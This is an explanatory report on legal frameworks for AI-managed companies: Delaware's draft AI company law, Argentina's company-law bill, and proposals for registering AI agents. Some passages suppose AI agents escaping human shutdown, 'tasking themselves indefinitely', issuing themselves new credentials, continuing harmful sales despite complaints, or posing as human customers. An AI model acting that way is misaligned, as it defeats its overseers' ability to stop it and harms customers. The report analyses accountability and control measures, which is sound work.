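| Technical supervisor | Within the company | To the employer | Usually dismissal at most | Can often pause the software | Good on the software | Technical, perhaps not commercial |
| Founder who guarantees debts | To the lender | If the loan requires it | Heavy | None from the guarantee | None from the guarantee | Not required |

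The registered agent is the easiest of these people to require by law but the least able to direct the business. The director comes closest to meeting the full definition, but Delaware lets a corporation's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and no general rule tests whether a director understands the business. A legal representative can be penalized even if somebody else makes the company's decisions. When a Chinese company ignores a court judgment, for example, the court can stop its legal representative from buying plane tickets or travelling on the fastest trains.

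One person can hold several roles and so meet more of the conditions for accountability. A sole owner who is also the director and has guaranteed the bank loan is identifiable to the bank, can stop the business, can demand to see everything and could lose their house, but may not be competent.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a founder guarantees a company's rent and bank loan, binds the company to follow an AI agent's decisions, and then hands over every password. If the agent begins to lose money, the founder owes all the losses but can do nothing to stop them. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports a similar fear among practitioners who manage AI agents in large organisations. They are terrified of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to shut them down. The founder's company has a clear owner, but that owner has no means of shutting the agent down.

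This founder still bears some blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such cases to a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the time of the accident but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The founder chose to give up control, and the prospect of liability was a good reason to test the agent first and cap its spending. Once the passwords are gone, liability can no longer influence what the company does. The landlord may get paid, but the company has no accountable human. A larger penalty for the losses would not help at that point, but a rule against giving up the power to stop the agent might have.

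The opposite case is an owner who can read every message and halt the agent at any moment, but who may have a financial reason not to prevent harm because of limited liability. Suppose the owner has put $50,000 into an uninsured company. A new product would bring in a profit of $30,000, with a one in ten chance of injuries costing $1 million. The owner would gain $30,000 nine times in ten and lose the $50,000 one time in ten, for an average gain of $22,000. The company could pay at most $80,000 towards the injuries, so the injured would bear an average of $92,000 in uncompensated costs.

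In American law, limited liability generally does not protect people who personally commit or direct a wrongful act, even when they act for a company. An owner who told the agent to ignore complaints about the chargers could therefore be sued. An owner who never looked at the complaints has a better defence, although a court might decide that failing to look was itself careless. Limited liability may therefore harm the company more than the penalty does, because it gives a powerful owner a reason to stay uninformed.

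At first, a person who runs a company of AI agents alone seems much better placed to be accountable. China is encouraging such businesses, and the Jiading district government's *AI-powered one-person companies take off in Jiading* (2026) describes entrepreneurs in Shanghai who use AI for customer service, finance, marketing and project management. China had more than 16 million one-person limited liability companies by mid-2025, according to The Star's *'One-person companies' taking economy by storm* (2026), though that figure counts companies whether or not they use AI. The founder owns the company, directs it and operates the agents, so the person who understands the system is also the person responsible for it. However, one person may not be able to follow what all the agents are doing.

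Junhai Liu, of Renmin University's law school, thinks Chinese courts can handle these companies without treating the AI as a legal person. In an article that Legal Theory Blog presents in *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026), he argues that AI without legal personality cannot be a shareholder or director or bear its own liability. He argues that the AI's business conduct should by default count as that of the company that deploys and benefits from it, and that the company's duties of care and record-keeping should increase with the AI's autonomy.

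Liu argues that a judge should establish which business the injured party actually dealt with before deciding who pays. Courts might treat these as one question. To identify the business, the judge should start with the public register, then look at how the contract was made and performed, where the money went and who controlled the algorithm. The order matters because Chinese officials use "one-person company" loosely, sometimes for sole traders, who owe their business debts personally. A properly registered company should keep its limited liability even if one person runs it with AI, but a sole trader should not gain that protection by using the label.

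Limited liability protects a sole shareholder less in China than in the second case. A sole shareholder in China who can't prove that the company's assets are separate from their own becomes liable for its debts. In the United States, the creditor usually has to prove that an owner abused the company form. If AI agents handle the money, the founder's proof of separate assets will be largely in the agents' records, so the founder has a strong personal reason to keep them in order. Liu wants courts to look for a "finance-algorithm-authority" chain of evidence, which presumably means records that connect a payment to the software's output and to whoever authorised it. He also recommends audits of the algorithms, human confirmation of important matters and a way to take over from the AI in an emergency.

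These measures would cover most of the six parts, but explanation would still be weak from day to day. An ordinary director expects questions from colleagues and shareholders, while a sole founder hears none until a customer, a tax inspector or a court asks one, which may be after the harm. There is also no second person to perform the emergency takeover if the founder is in hospital. Under IMDA's default rule, the agents would then have to hold back any action that needed approval, but without such a rule the company would keep trading with nobody in charge.

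## Two draft laws for AI-run companies, in Delaware and Argentina

Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws for companies run by AI agents, but neither draft has been enacted. Delaware's would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which must have an AI agent as its manager. The Argentine government's would let a company of any type declare itself automated, and would add a separate company form that runs on software rules. News reports describe both drafts as keeping a human behind the company. The human in Delaware's draft may do little more than receive mail. The strongest human role in Argentina comes from ordinary company rules, which the reports mostly overlook.

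### Registration and licensing

Registration records facts about a business. To register an ordinary Delaware LLC, someone files a short certificate and pays a fee, and the Secretary of State's office accepts the filing if the form is complete, without checking whether the founder is competent or the business is safe. A licence is permission that a business must get before it trades, and an authority can withdraw it. For example, a bar needs a licence to sell alcohol, and the authority can ask questions before granting it, attach conditions, and close the bar for breaking them.

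A company can easily satisfy a registration rule by naming someone who doesn't direct the business. A licensing authority could check whether that person understands the AI agent, watch them switch it off, and return a year later to see whether they still can. Licensing is more expensive because the authority needs expert staff. Applicants also have to wait, and established firms may persuade officials to keep competitors out. A licence protects people only if the authority checks the right things.

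The Delaware House of Representatives' draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), has a separate chapter for each approach. One creates a regulatory sandbox, in which a government lets selected firms try something new under supervision and waives some rules for them. The other creates the AIC itself. Argentina's bill, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), relies almost entirely on registration. It forbids registries to issue rules that restrict or add conditions to the law, and it gives them 24 hours to register a simplified company after checking the formalities.

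### Delaware's draft as a licence

A company that wants to run an AIC would apply to a Sandbox Committee with ten voting members. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would also have seats. The applicant would describe the business, its risks to the public, the laws it wants to be excused from and its plan for closing down. It would also have to disclose its own legal record and that of its key staff. The Secretary's office would have ten business days to make a recommendation, and the Committee would normally decide within 30 days of the application. A state agency could refuse to waive its own rules. A rejected applicant could not appeal.

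The applicant must prove that it has enough capital and that the AIC will too. The AIC must hold a minimum amount in cash or securities that it can sell quickly, and its assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by at least the same amount. The draft lets the Secretary of State set that minimum. An injured person's chance of compensation depends heavily on the figure chosen; a minimum of $10,000, for example, might cover a spoiled delivery but not a warehouse fire.

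The applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent and describe its emergency measures, but the draft does not require anyone to test the shutdown. The Committee judges whether the plan for monitoring and ending the trial is good enough. The owner may later change the agent's structure, abilities and training without swearing again that it can stop the new version, though it must update the operating agreement if the agreement's summary of the agent becomes wrong.

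AICs in the sandbox could trade only with entities, which the draft defines to exclude individuals. As an AIC, Luna could supply candles to another shop but could not sell one to a person who walked in. This would keep consumers from dealing with AICs directly, but it wouldn't protect someone who buys a faulty charger from a shop that bought it from an AIC. Before a transaction, the AIC would have to tell its trading partner who owns it, that the owner has limited liability, that the state does not endorse the business, and when the trial will end.

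Each trial may last up to 24 months. The Secretary of State or a designee can stop a trial immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its owner has broken the law, is breaking it or is about to. Harm to the interests of Delaware or its residents is also sufficient grounds. The owner can appeal only to the Committee. Officials seldom have this much power over an ordinary company, and it would make the licence an effective control if they learned of problems in time.

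Delaware's draft would keep much of the information from its trials secret. The owner must keep the trial's records for two years after it ends, report failures and hand over documents on request, but the draft exempts these documents from public records law. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, calls transparency a big question about the proposal. A supplier deciding whether to trust an AIC could not find out from the state how often similar agents had failed. The Committee must publish a final report, but only after the last trial ends.

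The whole act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. They could keep the company form and let the sandbox lapse. Anyone eligible could then create an AIC by filing a certificate, much as people create LLCs today. The capital rule would remain because it is in the company chapter, but the sworn shutdown statement, the warnings to trading partners, the ban on dealing with individuals and the power to stop a trial immediately would lapse with the sandbox chapter.

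### The owner's shield

An AIC has exactly one member, who owns it. Its manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". This reverses Delaware's rule that a corporation's directors must be human. A person may manage an AIC only if it loses its agent, and the member must then run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days.

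The draft also rules out Bayern's company without members. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change this. Bayern's approach relied on being able to remove a similar rule for LLCs.

One clause, § 81-103, covers how to prove what a company without human managers knew or intended. Courts would presume that both the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its abilities and training. They would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. If an agent kept selling chargers after receiving 40 complaints that they overheated, a buyer suing for fraud would not have to find an employee who had read the complaints. The clause could go too far, since an agent trained on much of the internet can derive many facts that it has never used. It also applies only to the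 agent and the company, so it doesn't help prove what the owner knew.

Another clause, § 81-303, gives the member limited liability. The AIC's debts belong to the AIC, and a court may not charge them to the member merely because the AIC was its tool, provided the AIC had enough capital at the time. The protection has two exceptions:

- The member used the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines "willful" broadly, to include violations that the member should have known about.
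- The member caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

These exceptions make ignorance somewhat riskier for an owner than it is under ordinary limited liability, but much may depend on the words "used" and "allowed". An owner who allowed an agent to move from selling chargers to selling medicines could be liable even without having suggested it. But if the agent defrauded customers within its stated business and the owner never looked, the owner could argue that they hadn't used the company for anything.

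A less noticeable rule might remove most of the member's protection from the company's debts. The member must keep adding money so that the AIC remains adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum at $100,000, an AIC has assets of $150,000, and a court orders it to pay $1 million to people its products have injured. The AIC would need more than $1.1 million to be adequately capitalised again, so the member would owe it at least $950,000. But § 81-303 protects members from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

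Even if the creditors won, they might not collect, because the member in the sandbox is itself a company. If it had only $200,000 besides its stake in the AIC, the injured people would receive at most $350,000 from the two companies combined, and the member's owners would normally owe nothing.

The AIC must also reimburse the member, under § 81-704, for what the member pays in lawsuits over its role as a member, and may buy insurance for the member. The main exception is a claim arising from the member's breach of its duties of loyalty and care to the AIC. Only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so the member itself is the party best placed to sue over its failure to supervise the AIC, until a court appoints a receiver to wind up the company.

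### Following the chain to a living person

The company chapter allows an individual to be an AIC's member, but the sandbox chapter does not. Only an entity may apply, the definition of "entity" excludes individuals, and the successful applicant must become the sole member. While the sandbox lasts, every AIC would therefore be owned by another company or a trust.

If that owner is a Delaware corporation, it has human directors, so the chain reaches people with some power over the business. But an LLC may have another LLC as its owner and manager, and so on. The draft forbids one AIC from being the member of another, but it doesn't expressly stop an AIC from owning an LLC that is the member of a second AIC. The Committee could reject such an application, but nothing requires it to trace the applicant's ownership to a human.

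The draft does require an applicant to name a person as its contact with the Committee. The AIC must also have a member representative, an individual who can act for the member, and must give the representative's name and contact details to its registered agent. The agent forwards lawsuits to the representative, who agrees in advance that Delaware courts can hear cases about the AIC in which the representative is a party.

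Under the draft, the representative has no duty to supervise the AI agent, has no power over it beyond what the member chooses to give, and faces no penalty for what the agent does. The public might not learn the representative's name, because the certificate that creates an AIC may list only the company, its member, its registered agent and its purpose. Whoever signs a filing must give a name and affirms under penalty of perjury that the filing is accurate, but a signature on a tax notice doesn't show that the signer understands the business.

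The draft's most precise requirement about when a human must be available applies to the registered agent. The registered agent must have an individual officer, director or managing agent who is generally in its office during business hours, and it must act for more than 50 other companies. The draft therefore ensures that someone is there to accept mail for the AIC, without ensuring that anyone is available to stop the AI agent.

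Cawley (2026) reports in the headline of *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* that an AI-run business would need "only a single human". One individual could indeed serve as both point of contact and member representative. However, the sandbox does not allow a human owner or require a human supervisor, though the headline could reasonably suggest either. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, describes a single human or corporate member behind each AIC, which matches the company chapter but not the sandbox.

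The same account describes a safeguard that is missing from the June draft. An agent's contract would bind the AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. The June text requires the agent to record every action, but it treats the agent as an ordinary representative of the company and doesn't mention a compliance system. The account may describe a later version or an idea that the drafters are still considering. Such a test would limit the harm a badly behaved agent could do to its own company, but it might hurt suppliers. A factory that had shipped 5,000 chargers could be owed nothing under the contract because the AIC's own software had failed to produce the proof.

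### Argentina's automated company

President Javier Milei's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would replace Argentina's entire companies law, and only a small part of it concerns AI. Under article 14 of the May text, a company is an "automated company" if it does business through AI agents or autonomous algorithms and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Its statutes must declare this, and its name must include the word "Automatizada". The company pays from its own assets for harm its AI agents cause.

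Article 14 requires no insurance or means of shutdown, and founders may set the company's capital at any amount. The definition is also easy to avoid. Andon Market, which an AI agent manages, would not qualify because it has shop attendants. A founder who did not want to advertise the use of AI could presumably hire one person for a few necessary tasks and leave "Automatizada" out of the name.

The bill's strongest rules about people are in its ordinary provisions, which also apply to automated companies. One or more human or legal persons must administer a company, and an AI agent is neither. If the administrator is another company, that company must appoint one human to do the job permanently. Administrators must act loyally and as carefully as a good businessman would. They may not delegate the post, and hiring an outside manager doesn't reduce their duties or liability. An administrator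 who let an AI agent decide everything and never checked its work would probably be in breach.

Argentina's bill comes much closer to requiring an accountable human than Delaware's draft does. The administrator is named on a public register, has legal power over the business, can ask to see its books, and owes damages for harm caused by carelessness or intent. Liability is never automatic, so an administrator who supervised sensibly would not pay for an accident that nobody could have prevented. However, the bill contains little about competence with AI, and members who are happy with their profits have no reason to complain about an idle administrator.

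The simplified joint-stock company could weaken these rules. Its statutes may limit or waive certain duties of its administrators, and the general rules on administration apply only where the founders have not agreed otherwise. A founder might argue that this freedom includes replacing the administrator with an AI agent. Another article requires courts to interpret mandatory rules narrowly, which would support that argument.

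The bill still lets judges set aside an automated company's separate legal personality if somebody uses it to break the law or frustrate the rights of others, even without proof that they meant to cause harm. The judges can then hold the members or whoever controls the company liable. The bill also bans people from lending their names as members and makes them liable without limit if they do. That article appears among the rules on ownership, so it might not cover a person who lends a name only as administrator.

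### The decentralised company and its promoter

The bill's other new form is a version of the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which software rules called the protocol determine how the company makes decisions and shares profits. The bill's general rules on administrators apply to a DAO only where they are compatible with the form, so the protocol can probably take over management. The founders must register an identifier for the protocol, report its replacement within 30 days, and ensure the system always links each share to an identified owner.

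A DAO must have at least one human legal representative on the public register, who acts for it whenever the law requires a person. The bill makes the representative liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the DAO's statutes or the instructions of the competent body, not for carelessness alone. This gives the representative more reason to obey the system than to question it, because someone who refused to sign a contract that looked dangerous could face a claim for disobeying instructions, while someone who signed it without reading it might not be liable.

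*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a human promoter with unlimited liability, and describes the bill as keeping a human liable for the company's debts. The promoter is whoever signs the founding document and arranges the registration. Under article 262, this person has unlimited liability only for obligations taken on to form and register the DAO, such as legal fees. Once registration is complete, the company takes over those obligations and the promoter is released from them. The promoter would owe nothing, in that role, to customers the DAO harmed after registration. The May text also doesn't clearly require the promoter to be human, since it uses the word "person", which can include a company, but specifies "human persons" for the legal representative.

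The May text doesn't support Stanciuc's report that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders. It defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business, and it does not make AI agents persons. It also requires a DAO to identify its owners.

Argentine officials would have less access to a DAO's software than Delaware would have to an AIC's records. They would need a court order to inspect parts of the protocol protected as trade secrets or intellectual property. The DAO would still have to supply information required by other laws. If anti-money-laundering rules require it to register with the financial intelligence agency, one of its human representatives would have to serve as its compliance officer.

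### A rival Argentine bill with a required human

Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's Cámara de Diputados, has proposed a different reform, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. The bill would keep registration fast but require every company to have at least one identifiable human, living in Argentina, who is responsible for it. For an automated company, this person would answer for the lawful operation of the AI system, for taxes, and for obligations to workers and consumers.

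A company that left the post empty for 30 days would face an unusual penalty. Its limited liability would stop covering debts that arose during the vacancy, and administrators and members who accepted or tolerated the gap would owe those debts personally. This would give members of a profitable company a strong reason to fill the post quickly, but not necessarily to choose someone capable.

Pagano's bill would also require companies to keep records from which investigators could reconstruct important automated decisions, and larger or riskier companies to insure against harm. Registries could audit up to 5% of companies under the simplified regime each year. These measures would help a court or an inspector after something went wrong. The bill does not expressly give the responsible human the power to stop the AI agent, and it does not require that person to know anything about the business.

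The table compares the people these three texts require, using the six parts of accountability set out earlier.

| Required person | Identifiable | Must explain | Penalty | Authority | Information | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware: member representative | To the registered agent | Not specified | None for the agent's acts | Only what the member gives | Lawsuits and notices | Not required |
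| Argentina: administrator of an ordinary company | On a public register | To members and courts | Damages if at fault | Yes | Can demand the books | General business care |
| Argentina: DAO's legal representative | On a public register | To authorities in some cases | Not for carelessness alone | Acts that need a human | Not guaranteed | Not required |
| Pagano's bill: responsible human | Yes, and resident | To authorities and courts | Answers for lawful operation | Not specified | Company must keep records | Not required |

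### Supporters and critics

John Nay and Daniel Gervais argued in 2023 for putting AI agents inside a legal form. Nay now has a commercial interest in the idea as the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, a legal AI company. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes Norm Ai as leading the partnership with the Secretary of State's office that is developing the AIC. Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, make the case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026).

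In a July commentary in Fortune (2026), they argue that a legal form makes an AI agent's conduct visible and traceable and gives injured people a defined entity to sue for damages. They compare the AIC to the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation, which were both contested at first and later widely adopted. The traceability argument has some merit, since the draft requires the agent to record everything it does. The argument about damages is less convincing, because injured people can already sue the company when an agent works for an ordinary one. The AIC would give them an entity to sue where none existed only if the agent would otherwise operate without an owner, and the sandbox is closed to such agents. If a business would have used its own AI agent anyway, the AIC may add a liability shield that protects the business's assets from injured people's claims.

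Supporters also want to learn about the technology before it spreads. They say a sandbox would let the state test how autonomous businesses operate, Spotlight Delaware reports. Some want the activity to happen in Delaware in particular. State Senator Stephanie Hansen said in a Delaware News release that testing AI agents in corporate governance would put Delaware "ahead of other states". This argument is about safety as well as business, because an AI-run company that forms locally is easier to inspect and sue than one that forms abroad.

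Delaware has money at stake too. More than a million businesses are registered there, and company taxes and fees supply over a quarter of the state's general revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, while ordinary LLCs have paid $300 in recent years. A trial with 100 AICs would bring in $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a state budget. Delaware would gain more by becoming the usual home of AI-run companies, as it already is for large American corporations.

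The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it wrote the plan together. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would chair the Committee, appoint two of its other members, set the minimum capital and supervise the trials. Norm Ai could gain if the final law required companies to use the kind of compliance software that The Innovation Attorney describes. These interests don't make the draft bad law, but they are a good reason for someone independent to judge the results, which the confidentiality rules would make difficult.

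The most prominent political challenge so far came from James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee. He wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October requesting documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Congress has mostly left company law to the states, but it could overrule Delaware by statute.

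In Argentina, El Cronista asked who would pay or go to prison if an AI committed fraud or bankrupted its company. The May text partly settles who would pay. The company pays first, careless administrators may owe damages, and a judge can sometimes hold the owners liable. The text adds no new rule on prison, so prosecutors would still have to find a human who took part in the fraud. El Cronista also asked how an AI could supply a company's starting capital. Under the May text, it couldn't do so alone, because it isn't a person and owns nothing.

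La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) noted that Harari's warning about AI chief executives was a response to Milei's plan. Argentine legal commentators have raised a more technical objection to the DAO, that a company governed by fixed code may be unable to adapt to events its programmers did not foresee. Human directors can hold an emergency meeting, but a protocol can only do what its rules allow unless somebody has the power to change them. This objection applies less to the automated company, because a modern AI agent is more flexible than fixed code.

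Hoel and Aguirre's rule requires a human who really controls the company, so it would probably exclude most AICs and DAOs as drafted. An Argentine automated company with an active administrator might satisfy the rule.

### Where the drafts stand

Delaware's proposal began with a legislative resolution asking the state's AI commission to draft a sandbox law. In its annual report, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) described a subcommittee working with a group that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed. The June draft has no sponsor or bill number, and on 19 November Quinn still described the law as a proposal. The draft is addressed to a General Assembly whose regular sessions ended in June, so supporters will presumably have to introduce a bill in the next General Assembly, which meets in January 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because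 it imposes a tax.

Argentina's bill has gone further. ANR's *El Senado debate la reforma de sociedades para crear empresas* (2026) reported that a Senate committee would open its debate on 24 June, with the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, explaining the text. The bill then stalled. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported that the government's senators revived it in August despite continuing criticism. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported that specialists gave the committee conflicting opinions that month.

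The government then decided to change the bill. The main amendment would concern automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The version that reaches a vote may therefore have different rules on human involvement from the May text. Adding a few words to article 14 could settle whether an automated company always needs a human administrator.

### Bans on AI personhood, and other licences

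Several American states have passed laws that seem to go in the opposite direction. Idaho barred AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment from personhood in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law prohibits government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, as well as for things such as plants and bodies of water.

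These laws conflict with Delaware's draft less than they seem to, because the legal person in an AIC is the company, not the agent that manages it. The draft counts the agent as a "person" in clauses about the manager, but this appears to be a drafting device that lets ordinary company language apply to software. Utah could therefore treat a Delaware AIC as a company from another state without recognising its manager as a person. How far Utah could refuse to admit such a company is a separate question about competition between jurisdictions.

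A ban on holding office would affect AICs more directly. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Under the bill, Ohio could not create its own version of the AIC. But a human director who approved whatever an AI agent recommended would comply with the ban.

Utah and Texas already run sandboxes that let firms try AI products with some rules relaxed. Both are based on the assumption that a conventional company is responsible for the product. Pagano's bill would allow small technology companies to run similar trials for up to 24 months, with the responsible human still liable, but an automated company could operate without joining a trial. Of these schemes, only Delaware's draft would require permission to create an AI-managed company.

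## Registered identities for AI agents

The Delaware and Argentine drafts would mostly register companies, but another proposal is to register the AI agents that companies use. An agent identifier is a registered, checkable label that links an AI agent to the person or company responsible for it. In January 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* described such labels, along with an "agent card" of further information about each agent. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024) raised the problem in Fortune that October. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, has since argued for making registration compulsory.

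Identifiers would let someone harmed by an agent find out whom to sue, and let an authority stop one agent without stopping the rest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares the second use to how an operating system numbers running programs so that it can monitor and restrict each one separately. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, thinks identifiers are most worthwhile where AI systems can have a large effect on the world, such as when they make payments or contact people, as an AI-operated business does every day.

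### One purchase, step by step

Suppose that Luna, the agent managing Andon Market, wants to order $800 worth of candles from a wholesaler that has never heard of the shop. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets out the general approach, in which an agent can prove on whose behalf it acts. The purchase might go like this:

1. A registry verifies a person. One of Andon Labs' founders shows a passport and proof of authority to act for the company.
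2. The registry issues Luna a credential, a digital document linking Luna to Andon Labs. It comes with a secret key that Luna uses to sign messages. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key without learning the secret one.
3. The founder gives Luna limited authority through a signed permission called a token. This one allows Luna to buy stock for the shop, up to $1,000 an order, until the end of the month.
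4. Luna sends the order with the token. The wholesaler's software checks the signature, the date and the spending limit, and asks the registry whether anyone has cancelled the credential or the token.
5. Both sides log the order and the token that authorised it. If Andon Labs doesn't pay, the wholesaler can ask the registry who is responsible.
6. If Luna begins ordering far too many candles, the founder revokes the token, and the next seller's check fails.

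Andon Labs' own computers may already have a number for Luna, but it would mean nothing to the wholesaler. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* calls such a number a local identifier and distinguishes it from a global one, which works anywhere on the internet and can lead back to the local one.

Luna might pass part of the job to another agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, describes cryptographic methods that prevent an agent from handing on more authority than it has. Luna could let a subagent spend $100 but not $2,000. But the survey also notes that an AI model may choose the limits, in which case the software strictly enforces a limit that no human considered. Delegation also complicates revocation. If two agents share a helper, cancelling one agent's permission should not stop the helper from working for the other, so one system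 lets the helper keep its access until no independent authorisation remains.

By revoking the agent's credential, a founder could stop the agent from outside even after giving it every password, provided the agent can't issue itself a new credential. Revocation wouldn't recall candles that have already shipped.

### Standards and payment schemes in 2026

Payment companies have already built parts of this system. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises the main schemes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a customer's approval as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, so a mandate for 100 candles would not cover 1,000. Researchers have proposed an addition that would stop anyone using the same approval twice. OpenAI and Stripe share a standard for checkout by agents, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant authenticate the agent placing an order.

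These schemes cover only the parties that use them. If one of Luna's candles burned down a neighbour's flat, the neighbour would have no contract with Visa or Google to rely on. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that covering people outside the schemes requires a public register.

Public standards are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that most businesses follow voluntarily. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how agents should prove their identity and how to tie that identity to a human's. They proposed building on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people give an app access to their calendar without giving it their password.

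The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session in November. The project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments, and the centre has yet to draft a project description. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) Businesses have a commercial reason to want the work finished. Respondents to a separate NIST inquiry widely agreed that security worries were holding back the adoption of agents, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

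NIST's first project would not cover Luna's order, because to the wholesaler Luna is an external agent from an untrusted source, and Booth and colleagues leave such agents for later. The first project concerns agents inside organisations, where the employer controls both the agent and the systems it uses.

Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI, while China had regimes for algorithms and chatbots. A government learns from a chatbot's registration that the product exists, but a seller needs to know more than that about an agent placing an order. Argentina's bill comes a little closer to meeting that need, since it would require a decentralised company to register an identifier for its software rules.

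### Hadfield's case for compulsory registration

Companies have registered agents so that courts know whom to summon, and Hadfield argues that AI agents need an equivalent. The AI agents on sale in mid-2025 could do without one because the user had to enter a name and card details for every purchase. When an agent works alone for days, its purchases are no longer linked to a person in this way.

Her example is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To pass, the agent would have to sign contracts with suppliers, rent warehouse space and perhaps hire people. Those suppliers, landlords and employees might later need someone to sue.

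Hadfield would enforce registration mainly through the people who deal with agents. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker may legally work, and banks have to check that a company is properly registered. A similar duty for anyone trading with an agent would be another case of coercive isomorphism, this time applied to software, and would spread enforcement over thousands of businesses. Revoking an agent's registration would also stop it from doing business, since it could find nobody to trade with.

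In August, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published a later, milder version, which came out of a workshop of 25 researchers, company staff and regulators. Each agent would also have a profile listing the AI models it uses, the tests those models have undergone, the person or company it acts for and the limits of its authority. But checking would be optional. A seller could ignore identity altogether, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. The scheme could start without new legislation.

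Leaving checks optional makes the scheme easier to launch but makes revoking a registration less effective, because the agent could keep trading with anyone who doesn't check. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for high-risk activities, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. A business can't operate for long without a bank account, so compulsory checks when accounts are opened might be enough to reach most firms.

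### Privacy, unregistered agents and stolen credentials

If every order carried the same registered number, sellers could pool their records and work out what a person buys. Hadfield and colleagues would use pseudonyms that mean little without the registry, so a seller could trace the responsible person when necessary without learning their name at each sale. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through legal process after harm. Designs of this kind usually have the agent show each seller a different pseudonym, in which case two wholesalers cheated by the same agent could not discover that it was the same one without the registry's help. The registry would also be a tempting target for attackers, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that identifiers could help attackers single out particular agents and their users.

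A criminal has little reason to register an agent. Hadfield answers that honest businesses would refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but they can refuse only if they know that they are dealing with an agent. NIST concedes in *Back to the Future*, a post on its website, that businesses may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from a human, especially when the consumer has given the agent a password. An unregistered agent could therefore pose as a human customer. Making every customer prove that they are human would close this gap, but people who have no agent would also lose time and privacy.

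*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without registration. An investigator puts distinctive content, called a canary, where the unknown agent will read it, and the company supplying the AI model searches its records for the canary to find the customer's account. These searches detected plain canary words almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. Canaries based on meaning still worked after paraphrasing, and trying to filter them out made the agent worse at its task. The method needs the supplier's cooperation, so it can't trace someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

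Agents shut out of banks might turn to cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents to refuse it unless a human explicitly authorises it. This would restrain only agents whose developers cooperate.

Stolen credentials are an older problem. Many agents carry tokens that work for anyone who holds them, and NIST complains that people leave such tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. The existing remedies are tokens that expire quickly, that permit only narrow actions, and that work only with a secret key the thief doesn't have. These mostly limit the damage from a theft rather than prevent it. Getting people to use them is difficult because sharing a password is quicker. NIST concludes in its post that, for consumers, the secure method will also have to be easy to use.

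### What the number is attached to

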